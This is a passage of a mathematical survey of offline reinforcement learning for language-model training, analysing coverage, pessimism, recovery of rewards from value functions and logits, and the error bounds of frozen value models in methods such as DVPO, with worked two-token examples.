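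$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|f(\tau)|\big] \lesssim \sqrt{H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]}.$$

The left-hand side is an average over whole sequences, but the bound contains the coefficient for state-action pairs.

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that, given the current state, the future does not depend on how the agent got there. So, given a state that the data policy visits often, the errors accumulated before and after it are independent, and their variances add. If the total error is nearly always small, both variances must be small. Large errors before the state can therefore cancel large errors after it only if each is nearly the same on every visit. States where these errors vary more must be rare under $\mu$, and they are at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as frequent under $\pi$. A sequence that avoids them has a small total error, because the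 partial sums of the error are nearly fixed at each step.

From the lemma, Jia and colleagues derive a bound for a reward model $\hat r$ that learns from $n$ sequences with only their total rewards. With high probability, the error in a policy's expected return is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Learning from outcomes is therefore no harder than learning from step-by-step labels, apart from factors that are polynomial in the horizon. In the environment with one state and two actions, the lemma multiplies the root-mean-square error by about 1,400 at 100 steps, where the ratio for whole sequences gives a factor of about $10^{15}$. Even 1,400 is too much for an error of 0.05, but enough data could reduce the error to a useful level.

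The lemma does not improve the bound for token-level text, where each prefix has only one possible history. In this case $C_{\text{sa}}$ equals $C$, so the simple bound $\sqrt{C}\,\bar\varepsilon_R$ is tighter by a factor of $H^{3/2}$. The lemma could help with language if one could replace the prefix with a summary on which both the reward and the rest of the response depend, such as the set of results already proved in a maths solution. Many different texts would then lead to the same state.

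Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for preference labels, but with a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the range of total rewards. At a range of 5, this factor is about 22,000. They regard it as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic model of preferences behind the usual reward-model loss. If raters almost always prefer one response, their labels contain little information about how much better it is.

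### Pessimism

If the data cover some policies well and others badly, the standard remedy is pessimism, which means choosing a policy by a lower bound on its value instead of the best estimate. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 0.80 ± 0.02 and another has 0.90 ± 0.30. Pessimism favours the first because its lower bound is higher (0.78 against 0.60), even though its estimate is lower.

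The guarantee follows in one line. Let $r^-$ be a valid lower bound on the reward, $\hat y$ the response with the highest lower bound, and $y^*$ the best response. Then $r(\hat y) \ge r^-(\hat y) \ge r^-(y^*)$, so

$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \le r(y^*) - r^-(y^*).$$

Pessimism makes the loss depend only on the uncertainty about the best response. Without it, the loss depends on the largest error among all responses, since any badly overrated one might be chosen.

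Jiang and Xie extend this to value functions. For each policy, their method keeps every value function whose Bellman residual on the data is small enough and takes the lowest value that any of them gives to the starting state. It then picks the policy with the highest such value. The chosen policy's loss relative to any other policy in the class depends on that other policy's coverage coefficient instead of the largest coefficient in the class. If the data do not cover the optimal policy, the chosen policy is still nearly as good as the best policy that they do cover.

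Jia and colleagues point out that if the policy is trained against a single learned reward model, the guarantee depends on all-policy coverage, whatever the training algorithm. Their pessimistic version needs only single-policy coverage, but it learns a separate reward model for each policy, so one reward model, and hence one value model, can no longer serve throughout training.

Pessimism can also reduce performance, because it rejects good responses when there is little evidence for them. In the example above, it loses 0.1 if the second response really is worth 0.90. Finding the lowest plausible value function is also a nested optimisation problem, which is hard to solve reliably with neural networks. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each prediction is simpler, but according to Jiang and Xie, such estimates are hard to get outside linear models, and the usual workaround, which treats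 the network's last layer as fixed features, loses the guarantee.

RLHF normally relies on a simpler substitute, the KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. Jiang and Xie consider this penalty weak because a logarithm grows slowly. If a policy produces a response with probability 0.01, the reference policy produces it with probability $10^{-50}$, and the two otherwise behave alike, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, while the coverage coefficient is $10^{48}$. With rewards and scores between 0 and 1, that response can shift the value by at most 0.01, but a reward model's raw scores have no fixed range, so the shift can be larger.

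Another option is to be pessimistic about the policy's improvement over the reference policy, $J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $J$ is the expected return. Jiang and Xie report that the resulting policy is never worse than the reference policy if the set of plausible models contains the true one. This option suits reward models trained on comparisons because, without discounting, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels in the difference.

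## Recovering a reward from a value function

Turning a reward into a value means adding up rewards over the rest of a response, so errors can accumulate and the data have to cover whole responses. The opposite conversion involves only two neighbouring steps. To recover the reward at a token, one takes its action-value and subtracts the policy's discounted average action-value at the next prefix. In matrix form, this rearranged Bellman equation is

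$$r_Q = (I - \gamma P^\pi)\,Q.$$

Researchers call this mapping the inverse Bellman operator. Huang and colleagues give no formula for its error $\varepsilon_{V2R}$, but one can derive an explicit bound in one line.

### The error at one token

Let $e = \hat Q - Q^\pi$ be the error of a value model $\hat Q$. Since the true reward satisfies the same equation with $Q^\pi$, subtracting gives

$$r_{\hat Q}(s,a) - r(s,a) = e(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, e(s',a').$$

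If $|e|$ is at most $\varepsilon_Q$ everywhere, the recovered reward is off by at most $(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_Q$. This bound has no factor of $H$ and equals $2\varepsilon_Q$ at $\gamma = 1$. At the last token there is no later value to subtract, so the error is at most $\varepsilon_Q$.

The two-token example reaches the bound. Under the coin-tossing data policy, the true action-values are 0.5 for a first token a, 1 for aa and 0 for ab. Suppose a value model gives 0.6, 0.9 and −0.1, each wrong by 0.1. The last two average 0.4, so the recovered reward for the first token is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the true reward is 0.

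For average errors, let $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ be the value model's root-mean-square error over the stored tokens. The second term in the error formula depends on tokens that $\pi$ would choose at the stored prefixes, so it needs coverage, but only for one step. With $C$ here the largest ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$ at any stored prefix, the root-mean-square error of the recovered reward is at most

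$$\big(1 + \gamma\sqrt{C}\big)\,\bar\varepsilon_Q.$$

If $\pi$ gives no token more than 1.1 times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, this factor is about 2.05 at $\gamma = 1$, regardless of response length. In the conversion from reward to value, the same ratio could produce a coverage coefficient of 13,800 at 100 tokens. However, the small factor applies only to the recovered reward at stored prefixes. If a later policy reaches other prefixes, the error at those prefixes depends on coverage of the whole text so far.

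### The error over a whole response

Errors in the recovered rewards can still add up when one sums them over a response. At $\gamma = 1$, the error in the total for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$e(s_1,a_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \Big( e(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_t)\, e(s_t,a') \Big).$$

Each term in the sum is the error for the token in the response minus the policy's average error at the same prefix. If the model overrates the chosen token by $\varepsilon_Q$ and underrates all the alternatives by the same amount, the term equals $2(1 - \pi(a_t \mid s_t))\,\varepsilon_Q$. This approaches $2\varepsilon_Q$ for an unlikely token, so the total can be off by up to $(2T-1)\,\varepsilon_Q$. With 1,024 tokens and an $\varepsilon_Q$ of 0.01, this bound is about 20.

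A response reaches this limit only if nearly every token in it is improbable. On the policy's own responses, each term in the sum averages zero, because the term subtracts an average over the same distribution from which the policy draws $a_t$. The average total is therefore off by at most $\varepsilon_Q$. The terms are also uncorrelated, so the error in the total has a standard deviation across responses of at most $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_Q$, or 0.32 for the same numbers. But searching for the response with the highest recovered total tends to find one whose errors are mostly positive, and the bound on the average doesn't apply to that response.

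When the reward is terminal, one can simply use the action-value of the last token, because including the rewards recovered for earlier tokens can only add noise. To test their value model against ordinary reward models, Huang and colleagues recover one score per response with what they call a "Bellman-style backup". The accuracy of such a score depends on which values the backup combines.

The reward cannot be recovered by subtracting $Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ for the next token in the stored response instead of the average over the policy's choices. At $\gamma = 1$, the sum over the response would then collapse to $Q(s_1,a_1)$, the action-value of the first token. In the example, aa and ab would both get a total of 0.5, although their rewards are 1 and 0.

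### Why small rewards are the hardest to recover

The error bound does not depend on the size of the reward. Suppose a total reward of 1 is spread evenly over 500 tokens, or 0.002 per token. A value model with a maximum error of 0.01 is wrong by at most 1 per cent of the total, but each recovered reward can be off by 0.02, ten times its true size. This happens because the conversion subtracts two nearly equal values, and their difference can be smaller than the error in either.

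This damage comes from errors that change from one prefix to the next. If the model overrates every action-value by the same amount, the errors cancel at $\gamma = 1$ for every token except the last. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error of 0.1 leaves only 0.001 at each earlier token. A test of the model's average accuracy will not show whether its errors change between prefixes.

### The round trip

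Starting with a reward model $R$, one can compute its value under $\pi$ and then invert the Bellman equation for the same policy:

$$(I - \gamma P^\pi)\,Q_R = (I - \gamma P^\pi)(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} R = R.$$

Converting the reward model to a value function and back returns the original model exactly, so its error is still $\varepsilon_R$. Combining the worst-case bounds for the two conversions gives a much larger figure. The first conversion can produce a value error of $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ and the second can multiply an error by $1+\gamma$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives $199\,\varepsilon_R$. This combined bound is loose because the second bound allows for any pattern of value errors, while the first conversion produces only patterns that the second conversion undoes.

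Model 2, one of the two inaccurate reward models in the earlier table, scores aa at 0.9 and ab at −0.1, the same action-values as in the example above. Its exact value for prefix a is 0.4, so inverting gives a first-token reward of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which is correct. The value model above assigned 0.6 to the same prefix. Both values are wrong by 0.1, but only 0.4 is consistent with the values for aa and ab.

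In practice, the solver leaves $\hat Q$ with a Bellman residual of up to $\delta$. The recovered reward then differs from $R$ by exactly that residual, so its error is at most $\varepsilon_R + \delta$. A residual of 0.001 at each of 1,024 tokens can make a value wrong by about 1, but it changes each recovered reward by only 0.001. Recovering a reward close to $R$ is therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate.

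### Inverting with the wrong policy

The round trip is exact only if both conversions use the same policy. Suppose one has the exact $Q^\pi$ for a reward $R$ but averages over the next tokens of another policy $\pi'$. Substituting $Q^\pi = R + \gamma P^\pi Q^\pi$ gives

$$(I - \gamma P^{\pi'})\,Q^\pi = R + \gamma\,(P^\pi - P^{\pi'})\,Q^\pi.$$

The second term is an error that more data will not remove, because $Q^\pi$ is already exact. For each token, it equals $-\gamma$ times the advantage under $\pi$, averaged over the tokens that $\pi'$ would write next. The inversion therefore penalises a token that leads to a prefix where $\pi'$ has improved on $\pi$.

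The proof by Huang and colleagues has this mismatch, because their value model approximates $Q^\pi$ but their formula for the recovered reward averages over $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training. In the earlier example, the value model is frozen at the coin-tossing policy's values. If $\pi_\theta$ now picks "a" as its second token 90 per cent of the time, the recovered rewards are as follows.

| Response | First token | Second token | Recovered total | True reward |
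|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | −0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| ab | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| ba | −0.08 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| bb | −0.08 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.7 |

The best response, aa, now ranks third. The recovered reward also changes whenever $\pi_\theta$ does, even though the value model stays frozen, because it is the reward that would make the frozen values correct for the current policy.

Even with the right policy, inversion can return only the reward that the value model was trained on. In one set-up, Huang and colleagues skip the reward model and train the value model on labels of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones. The best prediction under squared error is then the average label, so inverting the model gives 2p − 1, where p is the response's probability of winning its comparison. This probability depends on both the response's quality and which responses it was compared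 with in the data.

### The one-to-one relation and what behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, made the inverse operator popular. A traditional method learns a reward in an outer loop and, for each candidate, runs reinforcement learning in an inner loop to find the best policy. *IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids the inner loop by working with action-values alone. Its operator includes a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action. *RIZE* (2025), a later paper on imitation learning, writes this operator out as

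$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. Lemma 3.2 of *IQ-Learn* gives the same one-to-one correspondence for a fixed policy that *Inverse Preference Learning* relies on. The entropy term does not contain $Q$, so it cancels when one compares two action-value functions, and the error bounds above carry over unchanged.

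The correspondence is sometimes mistaken for a guarantee that demonstrations determine the reward. They reveal the policy, and many action-value functions produce the same policy. In the usual model, the demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, which stays the same if one adds a number $c(s)$ to every action-value at a state. The recovered reward then changes by

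$$c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')].$$

Such a change, known as potential-based shaping, does not change the optimal policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no bounded shift of this kind changes the two terms of the IQ-Learn objective that compare the expert with the learned policy. IQ-Learn can therefore fit the policy and define a reward consistent with it, but it needs a further condition to identify a unique reward.

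For text without discounting, this freedom affects the rewards of individual tokens far more than the total reward of a response. Adding 3 to both action-values at prefix a lowers the reward of the first a by 3 and raises the reward of either second token by 3, so the totals for aa and ab do not change. Only a shift at the prompt changes the total, and it does so by the same amount for every response to that prompt, like the free constant in a pairwise reward model.

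### Reading a reward from a language model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the inverse operator to an ordinary language model without training anything. Their starting point is that next-token prediction chooses logits to maximise the probability of the training text. The offline version of the IQ-Learn objective does the same for action-values, if the training text counts as the demonstrations. The logits are therefore a valid solution for $Q$, and inverting them gives what the authors call the "endogenous reward",

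$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model and $V$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ over the vocabulary. Over a complete response the values cancel, except for the one at the prompt:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

For comparing responses to the same prompt, the endogenous reward is the response's log-probability, which makes the method simple but limited. The theory assumes that the training text came from an expert who, apart from some deliberate randomness, maximized the reward one wants to recover. If a wrong answer is more common in the text than the right one, it gets the higher reward. Longer responses also tend to get lower total rewards, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

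The authors accept that they cannot bound the absolute error of the recovered reward, since many rewards explain the same expert. Their Theorem 1 instead concerns preferences between two responses to one prompt. If the model's log-probabilities differ from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ at any token, the predicted preference probability is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\alpha H}{2}\,\varepsilon_\pi.$$

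The factor arises because the difference between two totals can be wrong by $2\alpha H \varepsilon_\pi$ and the logistic function has a slope of at most a quarter. At $\alpha = 1$ and 500 tokens, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below 0.004. That is a very strict condition for a maximum over all tokens. A model that gives a rare token a probability of $10^{-8}$ when the expert gives it $10^{-6}$ already has an error of 4.6.

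Theorem 2 compares the language model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. The language model's loss relative to the expert is at most of order $H^2\varepsilon_\pi$, and the trained policy's is at most of order $H\varepsilon_\pi$. Li, Xu and colleagues present this as proof that the training corrects errors that compound over a response. But these are upper bounds, which don't prove that the actual losses differ, and the $H^2$ factor comes from allowing a reward of up to 1 at every token. With a terminal reward between 0 and 1, the same kind of argument gives the language model a bound of order $H\varepsilon_\pi$, the same order as the trained policy's.

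It also helps to work out which policy the training aims for. Without a penalty for departing from the original model, which is the case the theorem covers, the best policy always writes the single most probable response. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards $\hat\pi$, the optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \hat\pi(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

The training makes likely responses more likely and adds no outside information about which ones are good. It can still improve performance if the model's most probable answer is better than a typical sample. According to the paper, a second round with a reward taken from the trained policy would achieve nothing more.

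The initial experiments are consistent with this. On RM-Bench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2 per cent. The best trained reward model in the comparison averaged 70.1, and the best other method that needed no training averaged 64.6. The endogenous reward did much better than the best trained model on chat (84.7 per cent against 71.2) but worse on maths (56.7 against 62.1) and code (53.2 against 59.4).

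The reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. It ranked 76.9 per cent of academic pairs correctly with a system prompt for academic answers, but only 30.4 per cent with a prompt for entertainment. Reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The gain was largest on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4). In one example from the paper, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code partway through a solution. Favouring more probable text would be expected to reduce this kind of failure.

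### Bounds for recovering one particular reward

Recovering a single reward instead of a family of rewards requires an extra condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes the average reward at each state under a chosen policy $\nu$, so that $\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$ for a known function $g$. A common special case uses an "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, whose reward is known.

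The method, GenPQR, starts from the observation that $u(s,a) = \log \mu(a \mid s)$, the log-probability under the policy that produced the data, is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate $u$ with an ordinary classifier that predicts actions from states.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for $\nu$ with $u - g$ as the reward, for example by fitted Q evaluation.
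3. Subtract from each action-value the average under $\nu$ at the same state, and add $g$.

The recovered reward is therefore an advantage plus a known function. Theorem 3 gives its root-mean-square error on the data:

$$\|\hat r - r\| \le \sqrt{C_{\nu/\mu}}\,\Big\{ \|\hat Q - Q\| + \Big(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,\|\hat u - u\| \Big\}.$$

Here $C_{\nu/\mu}$ is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, $C_{\text{cov}}$ also accounts for coverage of states, and $Q$ is the exact solution for the estimated $\hat u$. As in the simple inversion, the error in $\hat Q$ carries over to the reward without a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the error in the estimated policy is multiplied by that factor because the second step converts it into a value. With perfect coverage and $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy error is multiplied by 100.

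This bound is hard to use for text because it requires a discount below 1 and its finite-data version contains $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest probability of any action. For a token with a probability of $10^{-8}$, this factor is 10,000. Anchors are also a problem. With a terminal reward, any token except the end-of-sequence token could serve as the anchor, because its reward is known to be 0 until the response reaches its maximum length. But the second step would then need values for a policy that always writes that token, which no normal dataset covers.

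Simulations compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its anchor values only from data on the anchor action. With 2,500 sequences and 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's mean squared error was above 4 and GenPQR's was below 0.5. DeepPQR has less data to learn from when there are more actions, since the anchor appeared about 6,400 times with five actions but only about 800 times with 40. This shortage would be much worse for a language model, which chooses between tens of thousands of tokens.

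The same paper proves that every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount are fixed. Often, then, one does not need to select a particular reward. The choice matters when the transitions or discount change, or when the reward itself is being interpreted.

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, recover a reward from human choices with a regression in place of the subtraction. They assume that a person chooses the action with the highest action-value plus random noise, which again makes the choice probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q)$. To settle the free constant, they also assume an action whose value is zero in every state. After estimating $\hat Q$ from the choices and computing $\hat V$, they find the reward function that minimises

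$$\sum_i \big( r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma\,\hat V(s'_i) - \hat Q(s_i,a_i) \big)^2 + \lambda\,\rho(r),$$

where $\rho$ penalises complicated functions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The regression is useful when transitions are random, because a single observed next state gives a noisy estimate of the average and the fit smooths out this noise. It avoids the double-sampling problem because $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ are already fixed. For text, the next state is certain, so the regression only smooths errors in the value estimates.

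For linear functions of $d$ features, their Theorem 3.5 bounds the error at every state and action, including those outside the data. The bound is the product of two parts. One measures how unusual the features of that state and action are in the data, and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ sequences if the data cover every direction well. The other, leaving out logarithms and the effect of the penalty, is of order

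$$(1+\gamma)\,H e^{H}\,|\mathcal{A}|\,d.$$

The factor $1+\gamma$ comes from the simple inversion. The much larger factor $e^H$, about 500 million at 20 steps, comes from estimating $Q$ from choices. If action-values can differ by $H$, some actions have probabilities near $e^{-H}$, and a tiny error in such a probability means a large error in the action-value. The authors leave open whether the $e^H$ factor can be improved. Because it reflects the range of the values, it should be far smaller for a terminal reward between 0 and 1, however long the text.

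### Matching totals instead of single steps

Preference labels constrain only differences between total rewards. In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) therefore argue that a loss on the Bellman residual at each step suits such data poorly. This loss trains the value function to match a learned reward at individual steps, where that reward may be wrong even if its totals are accurate.

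Their method, PVO, first trains a reward model $\hat r$ on the preferences in the usual way. It then uses the inverse of the optimal Bellman equation to define the reward that a candidate value function $f$ induces,

$$r_f(s,a) = f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\big],$$

and fits $f$ by minimising the "value alignment loss" over pairs of sequences $\tau^0$ and $\tau^1$:

$$\Big( r_f(\tau^0) - r_f(\tau^1) - \hat r(\tau^0) + \hat r(\tau^1) \Big)^2.$$

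Each term is a total over the sequence, so the loss is the squared difference between the two sequences' summed Bellman residuals. A constant error in the reward model's scores cancels, and residuals of opposite sign within a sequence offset each other.

For two responses to the same prompt, the loss depends only on how far each token's action-value falls below the best at its prefix. In the two-token example, a perfect fit to all four rewards gives a shortfall of 0.1 for a first token b, 1 for the second token of ab, 0.2 for the second token of bb, and zero for every other token. The best response is therefore aa. Adding 3 to both action-values at prefix a would not change the loss, so the fitted action-values are enough to choose tokens but cannot serve as a calibrated prediction of the final score.

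Comparing totals also requires varied data. If the dataset contained only aa and bb, the loss would set the combined shortfall for bb at 0.3 but would not determine how much of it belongs to each token. The method's guarantee therefore depends on coverage. Kang and Oh prove that, with sufficient coverage, the amount of data needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ for APPO, their earlier algorithm.

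In the practical version, a separate network approximates the maximum, and the observed next state replaces the average over possible next states. Kang and Oh report that PVO outperformed earlier methods on simulated control tasks, and that replacing the usual temporal-difference loss with theirs improved other algorithms trained on preference data. Fitting the reward model to 1,000 comparisons took less than a minute, while learning the values and policy took more than two hours. All the tasks involve continuous control, so the results may not carry over to language models, which choose from a finite vocabulary of tokens.

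## Training a policy against a fixed value function

A policy update multiplies each token's action-value by $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction in which a small change to the weights makes that token more likely. An error in the action-value therefore moves the weights too far in this direction, not far enough, or the wrong way. According to Lemma 3.1 of Huang and colleagues, the gradients from the reward model and the value model differ by at most $\kappa$, for which they give no formula. Subtracting one gradient from the other provides one:

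$$\|\nabla J_R - \nabla J_Q\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \|g_t\|\,\big|Q_R(s_t,a_t) - Q_\psi(s_t,a_t)\big|\Big] = \kappa.$$

### The size of the gradient error

Let $G$ be the largest length that $g_t$ can have. With a terminal reward and no discount, the error bounds for the two action-values give

$$\kappa \le G H\,(\varepsilon_R + H\delta + \varepsilon_Q),$$

where $\delta$ is the residual left by the solver that turned the reward model into $Q_R$. So $\kappa$ does go to zero as the errors do, but it can grow in proportion to the length of the response, and the solver's part can grow with the square of the length.

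This bound is usually far too high, because tokens that the policy is sure about contribute almost nothing. If the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the expected length of $g_t$, measured in logits, is $2\sqrt2\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.71 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.03 at $p = 0.99$. If a 1,000-token response has 100 tokens with $p = 0.5$ and the policy is certain of the rest, the expected lengths add up to about 71, while the maximum length of $\sqrt2$ at every token would give about 1,414. An error that is the same for every possible next token also has no effect on the average gradient, so only errors in the advantages matter.

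A small $\kappa$ does not by itself guarantee that a gradient step points uphill. The step is sure to point uphill only if the gradient error is shorter than the true gradient, which shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum. In the two-token example, suppose the policy tosses a coin for the first token and picks a as the second with probability 0.9, while the value model still has the exact values of the coin-tossing data policy. The true gradient for the log-odds of picking a first is $0.25 \times (0.90 - 0.88) = +0.005$. The frozen values give $0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.8) = -0.075$, which has the wrong sign and is 15 times as large in magnitude. Here $\kappa$ is 0.12, so the bound holds but does not guarantee the right sign.

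### Why errors on stored data are not enough

The average in $\kappa$ is over the responses that the current policy writes. The lemma bounds the errors only on the stored data. To get from one to the other, let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square gap between the two action-values on the data, and let $C_t$ be the largest ratio between the probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ and $\mu$ give to the first $t$ tokens. Then

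$$\kappa \le G\,\bar\varepsilon\,\sum_{t=1}^{H} \sqrt{C_t}.$$

If the two policies are identical, the sum is $H$. If $\pi_\theta$ can make each token 1.1 times as likely as the other policy does, the sum over 100 tokens is about 2,500 instead of 100, and half of it comes from the last 15 tokens. Without a limit on these ratios, the error in the gradient can be large even when the error on the data is arbitrarily small.

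Huang and colleagues concede that DVPO needs adequate coverage, but argue that the need for diverse data is "inherent to reward learning" and not specific to their value model. This is only partly right. Any method that uses a fixed reward model is less reliable when the policy writes responses unlike those that people rated. But PPO trains its critic on the current policy's own responses, so the regression reduces the critic's error on those responses. A frozen value model was fitted only to stored responses, so its errors can grow along with the reward model's as the policy's responses diverge from the stored ones.

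### Values that go out of date

More stored data can't remove the second source of error. One can split the error of a value model $\hat Q$ as follows:

$$\hat Q - Q^\pi = (\hat Q - Q^\mu) + (Q^\mu - Q^\pi).$$

Regression on enough stored responses makes the first term vanish. The second term follows from the performance difference lemma, which Jia and colleagues attribute to Kakade and Langford (2002):

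$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k>t} A^\mu(s_k,a_k) \;\Big|\; s_t,a_t\Big].$$

The current value exceeds the frozen value by exactly the advantage that the new policy gains on later tokens. If the first token is *a*, the second token has an advantage of +0.5 if it is *a* and −0.5 if it is *b*. A policy that picks *a* nine times in ten gains 0.4 on average, which raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9. If the first token is *b*, the same change in policy gains only 0.08. In general, a frozen model most undervalues the prefixes that only a strong policy can finish well.

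The gap depends on how far the policy has moved. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gap at a prefix to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. A divergence of 0.02 limits the gap to 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which is already the largest gap possible with these rewards.

Keeping the values up to date changes where training ends. Suppose training starts from the coin-tossing policy, learns separate probabilities for the second token after each first token, and follows the exact gradient. Starting with b is better at first, so the probability of starting with a falls from 0.5 to a little below 0.4. Meanwhile, the policy learns to follow a with another a. Once it does so more than about 80 per cent of the time, a becomes the better first token, and training ends at aa. With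 the frozen values, the probability of starting with a never recovers, and training ends at ba.

### The argument that rewards do not depend on the policy

Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, arguing that in open-ended tasks "rewards are largely policy-invariant" because a solution's return depends on correctness or preference, regardless of which policy wrote it. This is true of complete responses, but a value model must also estimate values for prefixes, which depend on how the policy completes them.

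The argument works better for some prefixes than for others. Two policies' values for a prefix can't differ by more than the gap in reward between its best and worst possible completions. That gap is often small near the end of an answer, and it may also be small in casual conversation if most competent models would finish a reply about equally well. In a half-finished proof, the gap can be as large as the difference in reward between a correct proof and a failed one.

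The design of the value model also conflicts with the argument. Its formal definition is $Q_\phi(\tau,s,a)$, where $\tau$ is a sample of the policy's answers to unrelated questions. $\tau$ indicates which policy will continue the text, which would be unnecessary if values were the same for all policies. Yet the analysis of the experiments describes the model as "policy-agnostic" and attributes its accuracy to this. The training examples described in the experiments consist of a prompt, a response and a reward, with no separate sample of the policy's behaviour. A model that ignores $\tau$ can't assign a value of 0.5 to prefix a for one policy and 0.9 for another.

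Even if the model uses $\tau$, a short sample may not identify the policy. In the two-token example, one policy picks *a* as the second token 90% of the time and the other picks it 50% of the time, so a response with *a* in that position is only 1.8 times as likely under the first policy as under the second. If the first policy is the true one, it takes about eight responses on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour.

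### What a frozen value does guarantee

Huang and colleagues add a corollary to their lemma, without proof, that DVPO "inherits the same monotonic improvement guarantee as PPO" if each policy update is small and the value model's error is bounded. Such guarantees rely on the advantages of the current policy, which a frozen value model no longer provides after the first update.

One counterexample is a policy that always writes a as the second token but still chooses the first token, a or b, by a coin toss. Its expected reward is 0.95, the average of 1 and 0.9. The frozen values favour b as the first token by 0.3, so every update, however small, makes b more likely and lowers the expected reward, until it reaches 0.9. The value error never exceeds 0.5 during training, but a bound is useful only if it is smaller than the differences in value between the available tokens.

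A weaker guarantee does hold. Suppose that $Q^\mu$ is exact and that at every prefix the new policy $\pi'$ chooses tokens whose average action-value under $\mu$ is at least $V^\mu$. Every term in the performance difference lemma is then at least zero on average, and so

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\mu).$$

The new policy is at least as good as the one that generated the data. In the example, always taking the highest frozen action-value produces ba and raises the expected reward from 0.65 to 0.9. In reinforcement learning theory, this training counts as a single step of policy improvement, even if it takes thousands of gradient updates.

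A frozen value model allows only one round of policy improvement, and further improvement requires evaluating the new policy. A policy whose second token is always *a* has values of 1 for prefix *a* and 0.9 for prefix *b*, so a second round of improvement finds *aa*. For text, $H$ exact rounds are always enough, because the first round makes the last token optimal, the second makes the last two optimal, and so on, though many responses would need far fewer.

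If the frozen values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon_Q$, a policy that follows them can lose up to $2\varepsilon_Q$ at each token, so its return may fall below the data policy's by up to $2H\varepsilon_Q$ over $H$ tokens. If the only error is in the reward model, and the frozen values are exact for $\mu$ under that model, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon_R$ for the whole response. This is because the policy still improves on $\mu$ according to the reward model, whose estimate of each policy's return is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_R$.

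### Using a value as a critic or as a reward

So far the value model has served as a critic, so the update for each token uses only that token's value estimate. One can also treat the estimates as rewards and train the policy to maximise their sum over the response. The two uses can lead to different policies even when the estimates are the same.

Recall that with a terminal reward and no discount, a response's advantages add up to its reward minus the prompt's value:

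$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = r(x,y) - V^\mu(x).$$

The constant $V^\mu(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so maximising the summed advantages of any policy, even a bad one, is the same as maximising the true reward. Action-values do not have this property. Their sum is

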